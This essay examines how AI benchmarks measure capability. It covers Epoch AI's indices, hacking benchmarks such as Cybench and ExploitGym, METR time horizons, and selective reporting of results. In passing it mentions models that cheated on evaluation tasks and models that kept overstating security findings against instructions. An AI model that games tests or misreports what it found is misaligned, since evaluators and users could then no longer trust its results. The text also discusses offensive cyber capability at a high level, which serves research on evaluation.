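Correlations between tests across many generations of models are also a poor guide to how well the tests agree on rivals released in the same month. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general ability and a part specific to that test, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, two tests would have a correlation of 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. Among close rivals with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation would be 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31. The correlation is lower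 because close rivals differ less in general ability, even though the tests are equally good in both cases.

The index also does not establish an order among four leading models, though it clearly places them all above GPT-5, which has 150 points. In Epoch AI's figures for summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1. Each score has a 90% interval about six points wide, equal to roughly five months of progress. Similarly, according to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's separate index in November at its maximum effort setting, but one setting lower the leading models were tied at 62.

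### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The general index is a weak measure of hacking ability, since Cybench was the only hacking test among its original 38 benchmarks. So in June 2026, Epoch AI built a separate version, the Cyber-ECI, from about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. The benchmarks include Cybench, CyberGym, the AI Security Institute's four tiers, and newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

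Epoch AI then compared each model with the straight-line trend in hacking scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. OpenAI released it 16 days after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview.

These intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 90% interval for the four-month gap would extend just below zero. They are probably not independent, because both estimates use the same trend line, and a mistake in its slope would move them in the same direction. The gap is therefore likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is stronger, since even the low end of its interval is three months ahead.

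The observers who considered GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview had relied partly on tests of an early checkpoint, a copy of Mythos Preview saved before Anthropic had finished developing it. Epoch AI found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. However, Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version on 7 April, and the comparison did not apply to that version, which Anthropic had described as a leap in hacking ability.

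The UK's AI Security Institute tested the stronger version on its two cyber ranges in May. The model solved one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 failed all ten attempts at the second range. Three successes against none is not much evidence by itself, because if the two models were equally good and had three successes between them, all three would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

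Saturation caused confusion even when testers used the right version. Suppose one model is a full unit better than another on the logistic scale. On a nearly solved test where the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one should score about 98%, a difference of roughly one task on a test of Cybench's size. On a new test where the weaker model scores 20%, the stronger one should score 40%. A table of mostly older tests would therefore make the two models look nearly identical.

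Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the Cyber-ECI came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the Institute's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. For SCONE-Bench, Anthropic collected 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money) that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every one it was tested on. The finding that it was seven months ahead therefore depends heavily on a few recent tests, which is unavoidable if the other tests can no longer distinguish between the models.

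Those tests do not stay useful for long either. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. GPT-6 Astra saturated the benchmark in September. Epoch AI has kept adding tests, and by late November the Cyber-ECI drew on 34 hacking benchmarks, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

### Judged ceilings and arbitrary units

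Critics can object that the index depends on judgements about each test's ceiling. The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, so Epoch AI rescales results on tests with impossible tasks. It counts 95% as full marks on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym, after ExploitGym's creators privately estimated that 60% to 70% of the flaws could give an attacker full control.

Epoch AI replies that any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more gives similar results, presumably because the models' scores were still far below that level. The choice matters more when scores are close to the ceiling. On CyberGym, with a ceiling of 95%, the gap between Mythos Preview's 83% and Opus 4.6's 74% is 0.67 on the logistic scale. If the true ceiling were 85%, the gap would be 1.82. Setting the ceiling too high can therefore understate the best model's lead. Epoch AI excluded some of Anthropic's newer exploit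 results partly because it did not know the highest achievable score.

The tests also count successes differently. Most of the Cyber-ECI's scores are pass@1, but SCONE-Bench allows eight attempts and OpenAI's cyber ranges allow 16. This is less of a problem if every model gets the same number of attempts on a given test, because extra attempts make the test easier and the fit gives it a lower difficulty. Changing the rules between models would be a problem. OpenAI altered its setup for capture-the-flag tasks before it tested GPT-5, so Epoch AI treats the results before and after the change as two separate benchmarks.

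Another objection is that the units have no natural meaning. Epoch AI agrees that a value such as 160 is meaningless on its own and says only comparisons between models are informative. In the index's formula, a gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, whatever the model's starting level. The points therefore have a definite meaning within the tests, but they do not measure how much more useful or dangerous a model has become. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, which is easier to interpret.

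Expressing the hacking results as months ahead of trend also avoids the arbitrary unit, because stretching the scale would stretch the trend equally. But Epoch AI scales its indices for hacking, mathematics and software engineering to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a sudden jump by one model but not whether models are improving faster in one field than in another.

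### Errors that tests share

Combining scores works best when the errors in different tests tend to cancel out. If 15 tests had independent errors of similar size, their average would be far more precise than any single score. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be only as precise as the average of about three independent tests (15 / (1 + 14 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9). An error that affected every test equally would not shrink, however many tests Epoch AI added.

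Ho and colleagues acknowledge several errors of this kind. Benchmarks often lack realism, cover only part of economically useful work and give models different tools from those they have in practice. The general index probably also leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar parts would roughly double its influence without changing the tasks or answers. In the Cyber-ECI, the AI Security Institute's four tiers count as four benchmarks. The tiers cover a wide range of difficulty, but any flaw in how the Institute builds its tasks could affect all four.

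Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks or publish only flattering results. For the general index, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and adds results that independent leaderboards publish whether or not they favour the developer. This reduces selective reporting but not training aimed at the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for the tests more aggressively, so the index may understate how far open models trail closed ones. The Cyber-ECI has less protection against selective reporting, because many of its scores come from developers' own system cards.

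Ho and colleagues suggest that users who want a more realistic measure can choose their own benchmarks or give more weight to those they trust. This helps only where suitable tests exist. In June 2026 the Cyber-ECI contained one test devoted to defence, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. To judge Mythos Preview's ability to find them, Epoch AI had to use the number of flaws that companies reported in their own software.

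## The view that a score measures the test and not the ability

Critics of benchmarks think all the tests share their most serious error, so an index such as Epoch AI's cannot average it out. A benchmark's name refers to a broad ability, such as reasoning or hacking, but its score measures success on a limited set of tasks. These critics treat a higher score as evidence about those tasks only, until someone shows that it also tracks the ability.

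### Benchmarks of general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that any set of tasks is finite and reflects the choices of the people who assembled it, so it cannot represent an ability that people use in endlessly varied situations. The paper compares tests of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" to a museum of "everything in the whole wide world" that Grover visits in a Sesame Street book. The museum has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, but its door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside.

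Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English-language tasks released in 2018. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. They did not base the choice on a theory of language understanding, and the benchmark left some aspects of language untested, such as how context changes what a sentence means. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. An analysis of ImageNet's 2011 version found that 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

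Earlier benchmarks were designed to measure narrower abilities. In the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation that closely resembled the work the systems were meant to do. In Raji and colleagues' account, the problems began when researchers used the same format to test general abilities. They cite Microsoft, which in 2021 called a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, "an important milestone toward general AI".

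Averaging scores across tasks does not solve this problem and can hide whether a system is accurate enough for any one of them. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might need 99% or more. They also reject expanding general benchmarks as a way to fix them, which they compare to adding rooms to the museum. They would keep benchmarks for narrow, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as audits, adversarial tests and close analysis of a system's errors.

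This is a strong objection to treating Epoch AI's index as a measure of general intelligence, but a weaker one to using it for prediction, since Ho and colleagues found that it predicted METR's time horizons fairly well.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Raji and colleagues argued mostly from two examples. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how common such weaknesses are in tests of language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522 candidates. Then 29 experts picked out the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

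| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

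Almost half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Benchmark designers also often chose tasks for convenience, and 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. To show why this matters, Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics exam that many developers use as a benchmark. Students sit it without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

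The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark creators. They should define the ability precisely, keep unrelated skills such as output formatting from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole field. They should also explain the limits of any reused data, check for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, analyse the models' errors and justify the claim that the test is valid. Error analysis would have been useful for the early hacking benchmarks. GPT-4o failed some InterCode-CTF tasks because the harness lacked a tool the model had tried to use, so its score partly measured the harness.

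Some of the review's percentages are uncertain because they depend on the experts' judgement. When two experts independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 and many tests that companies have developed. A benchmark may also be valid even if its creators gave no evidence that it is.

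Validity also depends on what someone concludes from the score. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of that subject, but they want more justification when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

One way to provide such justification is to check how a test correlates with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper, describes two standard criteria from the social sciences. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two hacking tests have a correlation of 0.9, but each correlates just as strongly with a mathematics test, the results give no sign of a hacking skill separate from general ability. The broad correlations that support Epoch AI's index therefore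 make it harder to show that any one test measures the skill in its name.

This check needs at least two tests of the same ability, and developers do not always report two. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which benchmarks from its sample appeared in 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three of the releases included the accuracy score from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and in two of those it was the only measure of bias.

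### Goodhart's law

A test that was valid when it came out may not stay valid. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being informative once people make it a target.

A new test usually gives a fair picture of ability at first because nobody has yet built a model with it in mind. If the test becomes popular, customers and journalists start to compare developers by it. Developers then run it, or something similar, many times while building a model and keep whatever changes raise the score. They may add training data that resembles the test, adjust the training method or teach the model to answer in the expected format. Some of these changes improve the underlying ability and others help only on the test, but nobody can tell from the score which kind produced a gain. Once the easy improvements in ability run out, more of the gains come from changes that help only on the test, so the score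 rises faster than the ability.

A model can become fitted to a benchmark without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues compare this to the repeated use of a validation set, the data researchers use to tune a model before its final test. Each decision based on that data fits the model a little more closely to the data's quirks.

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the variant's ability and a part specific to the test. Across the variants, ability has a standard deviation of 1 point and the test-specific part has one of 3 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the top variant raises the expected score by 4.9 points. Only 1 / (1 + 9), or a tenth, of that gain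 comes from ability, which is about half a point. If the two standard deviations were swapped, 4.4 of the 4.9 points would come from ability.

Goodhart's law predicts that scores will overstate ability, but not by how much. Training for a test can be good if the test closely resembles the work, because the model also gets better at the work.

Targets also influence what researchers work on. Raji and colleagues give the example of chess, which in the 1960s led AI researchers to concentrate on searching through long sequences of moves and neglect other approaches. That research improved computer chess, but chess was a poor guide to the rest of AI.

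### Which scores developers publish

Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which results to publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one model release. The few in wide use included GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2025.

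Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different skills, sometimes changing the description between their own releases. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks include mathematics, including all six that Baack and colleagues class as tests of reasoning and knowledge. They conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices".

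Some of this variety is harmless, because the 139 models include image, audio and video generators, which need different tests. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, where developers often report results missing from the announcement. But a customer who compares two announcements will often find few tests in common.

Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Among the benchmarks from 2025 that Western developers highlighted, 64.5% of the authors worked in industry.

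Missing scores are hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a mathematics test. Saturation is a plausible reason, but the paper warns that developers may also drop a test for cost or strategic reasons. The omission makes comparison harder for smaller developers, because Indian models have their best results on these two tests.

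Public rankings might seem to protect against selective reporting. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes one of the best known, Chatbot Arena. A user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only their preferred variant's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

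A developer that tests ten variants and releases the best one may have released a better model, so the gain in score is misleading only to the extent that the variants were equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports experiments on the real site in which submitting several variants gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical. When the models are identical, the gain comes entirely from luck and should fade as the published model collects more votes. But an answering style that appeals to voters without being more useful would keep its advantage.

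Developers also choose how to run a test. According to The Decoder, an Epoch AI analysis found that they rarely disclose many of the choices that affect scores. Two of the most important are the harness and the company whose servers run the model.

### A security company's complaint

In March 2025, Dean Valentine complained on the forum LessWrong that models' scores kept rising while their usefulness to his company, ZeroPath, barely changed. ZeroPath uses language models to search customers' code for security flaws. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, thought people would take the complaint more seriously because it came from an optimist.

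In *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, Valentine describes a large improvement in mid-2024, when his team at ZeroPath replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company's internal benchmark began to saturate, and the written descriptions of flaws improved too. Over the next nine months or so, an updated version of Sonnet brought a small gain and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an even smaller one. OpenAI's reasoning models brought none, although developers were announcing much higher scores. ZeroPath's scanner improved in that period, but through ordinary engineering. Founders of AI companies in other industries told Valentine similar stories.

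One explanation Valentine considered was that developers might be cheating by training on the answers, which he guessed was partly true. Another was that the benchmarks might not track usefulness. He argued that IQ tests predict other things about people partly because people don't train for them, whereas most AI benchmarks resemble standardised exams made up of short, self-contained problems. He bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam would still be unemployable as a software engineer.

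His third explanation was that the models were capable enough but did not do what he wanted. ZeroPath's customers have more security alerts than they can handle, so they want only reports of flaws in software that is in active use and preferably reachable from the internet. The models kept reporting "potential" problems even when told this in their instructions. Valentine suspected that training for live conversation had taught them to sound smart, which is a minor nuisance in a chat but a serious problem in an automated system.

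The replies weakened the first explanation. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company had several safeguards against test data leaking into training, though some might slip through by accident. Another commenter cited a test by the search company Kagi, which keeps its questions private. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44% on it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 69%. Leaked answers cannot easily explain these gains, but the test uses self-contained questions, on which Valentine accepted that models might be improving.

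The same Google DeepMind employee largely agreed with the second explanation. The employee said that the company worked to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks and that there was probably some overfitting, especially to Chatbot Arena. The employee also said that benchmarks used to predict usefulness reasonably well but mostly no longer did, "presumably because of Goodhart reasons". This is only one employee's impression, but it carries some weight because it does not flatter the employer.

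Other replies questioned Valentine's own measurements. One commenter asked whether his internal benchmark was saturated and so could not have registered later improvements. Saturation would not explain why his developers also saw little difference when they looked for new flaws. Someone else who worked on the same kind of security testing had seen the same pattern, but did not know whether the cause was the models or the prompts, which the team had not yet adapted to OpenAI's reasoning models.

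Later models seem to have changed Valentine's mind. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a reader asked whether his experience was unchanged. The reply, apparently from Valentine, was that it was "completely different" and that the flaws his company was finding using OpenAI's latest Codex models were "crazy".

ZeroPath reported more cautious findings from its own test. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 pieces of code with known security flaws. With good prompts and tools, it found up to 28.5% of them, or about 124, but its results were inconsistent and it raised many false alarms. Walker still thought it was better at finding defects than any earlier Anthropic model. ZeroPath sells a more elaborate scanner, so it benefits from results that make a model look insufficient on its own.

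Opus 4.6 solved almost all of the Cybench tasks Anthropic gave it, so anyone who took that score as a measure of general hacking ability would have expected far more than 28.5%. The two results are compatible because a capture-the-flag player knows that a weakness exists and can tell when the attack has worked, while someone reviewing ordinary code has neither advantage.

Other reports from 2026 also describe rapid improvement in practical security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security company Forescout found 55% of the models it tested had failed basic vulnerability research a year earlier, but all of them now completed it. Valentine's complaint was probably accurate for his product in early 2025, but it soon became outdated.

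### Whether a gap exists in a given case

The critics show that a score can rise without a matching improvement in ability. To show that this has happened with a particular model, they need a second measurement of the same ability, such as a score on new questions of the same type. Bean and colleagues report that models did markedly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that contamination had raised the original scores. If the models had done about as well on the new problems, there would have been much less reason to suspect contamination.

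A second measurement needs as much scrutiny as the first. Valentine's experience came from one product, built around particular models and prompts, and his benchmark may have been saturated. If test results were evidence only about the test, his results would not be evidence about usefulness in general either. The critics' view is more defensible if it claims only that the evidence gets weaker the further a claim goes beyond the tasks tested.

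If training aimed at a test adds ten points to every model's score, the scores exaggerate what the models can do, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when some developers tune their models to the test more than others and the leading models are only a few points apart.

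## The view that scores understate what models can do

Critics who suspect developers of tuning their models to tests expect scores to exaggerate ability. Safety evaluators, who check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, worry more that scores understate what a model can do. If they wrongly conclude that a model cannot break into a company's network, its developer may release it without safeguards.

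People who hold this view argue that a success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. A model that breaks into a test server once has shown that it can, provided it did not cheat. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, lacked a tool or needed a second attempt. They therefore treat a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

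The tasks may also be too short or too easy to show a model's limit. A model that solves every task scores 100%, whether it barely managed the hardest ones or could have solved much harder ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in terms of human work and in principle has no maximum.

### How a time horizon is computed

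METR first measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

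Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function that Epoch AI's index also uses, t is the length of the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to 16.

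If a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, β is about 0.69 and the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). Such a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would solve 16 / (16 + 4), or 80%, of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours. It would solve 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. These lengths indicate how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

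The curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption. For models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

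The horizons also depend on which tasks METR uses and whom it times. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so the estimated pace of progress is more reliable than any one horizon.

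### When a model solves even the longest tasks

The fit needs some failures to put an upper bound on a model's horizon. Suppose the six longest tasks in a test each take an expert ten hours, and a model solves all six. Under the simplified formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would do this 26% of the time, one with a horizon of 100 hours 56% of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,000 hours 94% of the time. Longer horizons always fit the result better, so the best estimate is infinity. The result does give a lower bound, because a model with a horizon below about 15 hours would solve all six less than 5% of the time.

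The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was close to this point in May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a set of hacking tasks. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

The models managed this with at most 2.5 million tokens per task, a cap that AISI keeps low so that results stay comparable over time. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved the sixth long task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

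In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the slower pace and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump, and it had too few long tasks to measure precisely how far above the old trend they were.

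METR had the same problem with software tasks. Its enlarged January 2026 set had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. By February, METR (2026) considered even this set "nearly saturated". In May it put the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates near this limit can also change depending on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated.

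The two organisations agree more closely on the pace of progress. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. This partly supports AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, though METR's tasks include some on cybersecurity.

METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

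### What a larger token budget reveals

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most, because models generally need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, estimates that models need thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. These figures are rough at best, and they rise faster than AISI's own fitted curve, in which the number of tokens grows no faster than the time a person needs.

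AISI and the testing company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a selection of AISI's hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens.

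Time horizons change even more. For the best models, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the May set, so it probably depends on extending the curve beyond the data. The two-hour estimate is surprising because in May Mythos Preview had solved every task of eight hours or more with 2.5 million tokens. The best models may fail enough shorter tasks to lower the estimate, which would be another sign that the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model.

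The token budget also affects how fast progress appears, since newer models make better use of a larger one. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. Even 91 days is much shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, presumably because the new trend covers only recent models. By 25 November 2026, AISI had listed no newer post on time horizons.

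More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. Results like this keep the lower-bound argument testable. If a model's score has stopped rising as the budget grows, the claim that it would have done better with more tokens needs other evidence, such as a better result in a different harness.

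### Tidy tasks and everyday work

A test's design can also make a model look better than it is in use. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge that builds up over months. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that someone who knows the project would often be faster.

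In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on work that takes people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is about four hours. Naam extrapolates the chart to newer models and finds that its horizons are 33 and 41 times the company figures.

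Part of the gap may come from how METR measures human time. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Correcting for this would reduce his factors to about three and four. The OpenAI figure also depends on Naam's own adjustment, which raises the company's reported success rates to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

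METR's November update also includes work that a program cannot easily grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A long horizon on checkable tasks is thus a poor guide to a model's judgement, even if it understates what the model can do on those tasks.

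### One model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the harness that used OpenAI's context management, which controls what information the model can still access during a long task.

The lower score shows how Astra compares with other models on the same software. The higher score measures what Astra can achieve with software that suits it, which is more useful to a customer who has access to the same features and to a safety evaluator who wants to know what the model could do in skilled hands. But anyone who compared Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score in the Standard harness would credit Astra with 37 points that came from the harness.

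Safety evaluators can cite the 62.7% as a clear underestimate, since Astra solved almost everything with better support. A critic can reply that this support made the test easier by managing the context, whereas in the Standard harness Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward. That objection holds if the choice is part of the ability the puzzles are meant to test. If it is just a practical obstacle, the higher score better measures Astra's ability to solve the puzzles.

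Other harness changes make less difference. In January 2026 METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. These differences are small compared with the margins of error. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates, and both did better in Vivaria.

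### Repeated attempts

A tester can spend a large budget on one long attempt or on several shorter ones. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). A developer could truthfully report either number for the same model.

A model that averages 20% on a benchmark will not necessarily reach 89% with ten attempts, though. If it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts add nothing. Real models fall between these extremes. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of just over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

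Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks in a benchmark, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest half the time. Its average score on one attempt (pass@1) would be 50%. If a task counted as solved when any of ten attempts succeeded, the score would rise to 67%. A model with a 50% chance on every task would also have a pass@1 of 50%, but would reach 99.9% with ten attempts. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore differ greatly in how many tasks they can solve, and repeated attempts are a way to find out which tasks are beyond a model.

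The higher figure is more useful when a success is easy to recognise. A hacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. But if a model writes ten analyses of a suspicious log file and one is right, the user still has to work out which one.

Attempts also cost money. At the 50-million-token limit, a run in AISI's experiment cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If a $10 attempt succeeds 20% of the time, each success costs $50 on average. Irregular proposed this "cost per success" as a measure of whether an attack is affordable. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong.

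### How budgets and prices change a ranking

In *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer put models on a common scale by limiting how much money each could spend. They ran each model three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges in the same harness, usually with a cap of $2.10 per run. They then used the records to check which runs would still have succeeded with a cap of 80 cents. They also tested the models on a defensive task of 31 questions about security logs from simulated attacks on a company.

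| Model | Cap per run on Cybench | Cybench success | Cost per successful run | Defensive test ($2.10 cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $0.39 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $0.48 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | $0.44 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $1.06 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $0.34 | – |

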